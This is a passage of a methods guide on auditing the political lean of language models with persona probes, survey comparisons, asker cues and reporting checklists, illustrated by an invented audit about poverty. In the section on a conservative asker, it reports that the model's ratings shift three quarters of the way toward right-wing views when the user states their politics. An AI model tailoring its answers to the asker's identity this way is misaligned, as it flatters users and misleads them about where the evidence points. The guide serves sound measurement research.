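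One odd answer is weak evidence of an assumption, though. The auditor should check how much the rating of statement 4 changes when she rewords the default prompt, and she should also have the model rate the opposite claim, such as "Most arguments about poverty are about values, which research can't settle". In an audit with a hundred statements, a few will have large remainders by chance, so she would have to retest those with new wording.

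### Real people instead of personas

The auditor now finds a survey that put the same four statements to real people. Left-wing respondents average (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1) and right-wing respondents (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1). With these averages as L and R,

D − L = (0, 0, 0, 1)

R − L = (−1, 1, −1, 0)

position = 0/3 = 0

On the first three statements, the default's ratings are the same as the left-wing average. The personas had made the default look more moderate than it is, because the gap between them is twice as wide as the gap between real people. If the personas have the right midpoint but stretch the gap by a factor k, then

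position between personas = 0.5 + (position between people − 0.5) / k

With k = 2, a default that belongs at 0 appears at 0.25. Exaggeration of this kind always pulls the index towards the middle.

A factor of 2 is realistic. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the human gap, depending on the model and the survey. Two samples of real people gave ratios of 0.98 to 1.09. With the simulated ratios in the formula, a default exactly at the real left-wing average would appear between 0.14 and 0.28.

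Strong separation between personas is a poor reason to choose a model or prompt, because it doesn't show that the model plays them well. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* compared pairs of model versions with human surveys and found that picking the version that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the match with people. Adjusting the temperature reversed most of that decline but left errors in how the groups ranked.

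The remainder is still (0, 0, 0, 1), but the survey makes it more informative. Without the survey, both personas might have been wrong about statement 4. Real people on both sides also disagree with the statement on average, so the default's answer is unusual, though some individuals will share it.

With 100 survey respondents in each group and a standard deviation of 0.7 points on every statement, sampling error alone would move the index by about 0.1 in either direction, assuming the errors on different statements are unrelated.

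### A conservative asks

Next, the auditor removes the personas and adds an asker cue, "As a conservative, I'd like your view on this statement." The default moves to (1.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2). Measured between the real groups,

position = (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 3 = 0.75

Paraphrases of the default prompt had moved the index by at most 0.1 in either direction, so a shift of 0.75 is far above the noise floor. The cue imitates a real experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel, in which the spread between repeated runs was also small, about a fifth of the average shift under the conservative cue.

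The rating of statement 4 hasn't changed. In this audit, the model's assumption about research, which doesn't fit on a left-right scale, is steadier than its political lean. But a conservative asker gives the model little reason to change its answer about research, so the auditor would learn more from an asker who distrusts experts.

An auditor should report both how far the model moves and how close it ends up to each asker's group, because the two measures can suggest different conclusions. Suppose that a progressive asker leaves the index at 0. The model has then moved 0.75 for the conservative and not at all for the progressive, which looks like favouritism towards conservatives, but it ends up level with the progressive's group and a quarter of the way short of the conservative's. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave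 seven leading models 12 political personas and found the same conflict. Because the models' defaults weren't in the centre, the direction in which a model moved furthest could differ from the one in which it came closest to its target. They argue that this explains why earlier audits disagreed about which way models are easier to push.

An imbalance in the questions can also shift a score. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements in the Political Compass that the right would agree with and 20 that the left would, so someone who answered "agree" to everything would score about 0.26 to the right on a scale from −2 to 2.

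The invented audit leans the other way, because the left supports two of the three statements that separate the groups. If a habit of agreeing added 0.3 points to every rating, the index would fall by 0.1, which equals the noise floor. Adding a fourth statement that the right supports, with a gap of the same size, would cancel this effect.

### Four answers from one model

The auditor now has four values of the index for the same model:

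| | Between personas | Between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Asker not described | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conservative asker | 0.625 | 0.75 |

If she waits to see these before choosing her main result, she can easily defend describing the model as moderately left, fully left, slightly right or mostly right.

Published work has the same problem on a larger scale. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a well-known test by Argyle and colleagues of whether simulated survey answers correlate with one another in the same way as real ones. He tried 66 reasonable set-ups that differed in the model, its settings, the prompt format and the information about each person. Thirteen didn't produce enough usable answers. Across the other 53, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original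 study.

Cummins also could not find one set-up to recommend. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a high temperature, with full information about each person, did best on this test, but the same set-up ranked near the 27th percentile on a different test that used two psychological scales.

He advises researchers to fix the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, and to publish the results of all the plausible set-ups together. Anyone who tunes a set-up to match human data should choose it on one part of the data and test it on another. In the poverty audit, researchers should decide before asking the first question that the main result is the default with no asker described, measured between real groups. They should still report the other three values as checks.

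### What the auditor may conclude

A careful conclusion would read:

With an empty system prompt, the model's average ratings match those of left-wing respondents on three statements about poverty. Its ratings also indicate agreement with a fourth statement, that research could settle most arguments about poverty, while the average ratings of left-wing and right-wing respondents do not. When the user claims to be conservative, the model's ratings of the first three statements move three quarters of the way to those of right-wing respondents, much further than they move when the prompt is reworded.

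Four statements about poverty aren't enough to conclude that the model is left-wing, and a conservative user would see mostly right-wing answers. Political lean also varies by topic. Barmettler found that models' answers to the Swiss questionnaire were significantly left of centre in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media.

The result for statement 4 didn't change with the conservative asker, and one cue doesn't represent every user, so the auditor can't conclude that the model has no position and tells people whatever they want to hear. She also hasn't tried an ordinary asker with no stated politics, so she doesn't know how much of the default lean is accommodation.

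### Which claims need which checks

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding whether a test supports a claim about an AI system. Stanford HAI's related brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, reduces it to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The table applies those questions to persona probes.

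| Claim | Checks it needs | Result in the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| The default answers more like the model's left persona than its right persona. | Separate conversations, repeated runs, reworded default and persona prompts | Supported if rewording the personas changes little |
| The default answers like real left-wing people. | Human answers to the same questions, a balanced set of statements, some unpublished questions | Supported on three published statements, with unbalanced wording |
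| The default assumes something that neither side does. | Human answers, a noise floor for that statement, the opposite wording, the same premise on other subjects and in free writing | A promising lead from one statement |
| The answers depend on who is asking. | Opposed asker cues, at least one non-partisan asker, a noise floor | Supported for one conservative cue |
| The default leans left on politics. | Many topics, more than one kind of test, several askers | Not tested |
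| The model has a stable disposition. | New questions, new wording, behaviour in tasks that the prompt doesn't describe | Not tested |
| Another model, or the next version, has the same assumptions. | The same audit on that model | Not tested |

The last check is worth running even when a developer releases only a small update, because *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* reports that persona effects could be "predictable without being portable".

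### What persona studies leave out

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used personas, published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and early 2025. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% studied a "general population" without defining it. Thirty mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. Sixty percent used the model in a setting unlikely to resemble real conversations, and none discussed how the researchers' own backgrounds might have shaped the design.

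Some of these omissions are harmless. About one paper in nine used fictional characters or simulations, and a fictional character doesn't need to match census data. Persona probes also use artificial questions on purpose, which is a problem only if the researcher makes claims about everyday use.

Leaving the population undefined is much more serious for a probe. "Left-wing Americans" could mean registered Democrats, people who call themselves liberal, or people who feel warmly towards a Democratic politician. Each group has its own average, so the same default would get a different index against each.

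Sharing materials is more common but often incomplete. Batzner and colleagues found a link to supplementary material in 78% of the papers, but some of those papers shared only a few sample personas or part of the code that generated them.

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a broader checklist for behavioural and social science, with 14 core items such as the exact model version, the settings, the prompts, the handling of unusable answers and any funding from AI companies. It also covers whether researchers revised their prompts after seeing early results. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed copy of the checklist. In it, the researchers disclose that they set no system message, don't report the models' sizes, and used model names that may later point to different versions.

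*GUIDE-LLM* makes it optional to discuss whether the test questions were in the model's training data. That discussion should be compulsory when a persona probe uses a famous survey.

In addition to the details of the default condition, the report of a persona probe should include:

- the claim, the main comparison and the planned checks, with the date when the researcher fixed them
- the population that each persona represents, and how the survey defined it
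- the full text of every persona, the source of its facts, and any part that a model wrote
- the exact wording of every question, which group tends to agree with it, and whether the model could have seen it in training
- the average default, persona and human answers to each question, with the number of runs and respondents
- the position index and its remainder, measured between personas and, where a survey exists, between real groups
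- the noise floor for the index and for any single answer that the researcher interprets
- the results of every set-up the researcher tried, including the ones that didn't work
- the code, the raw answers, and any money or free access that an AI company provided.
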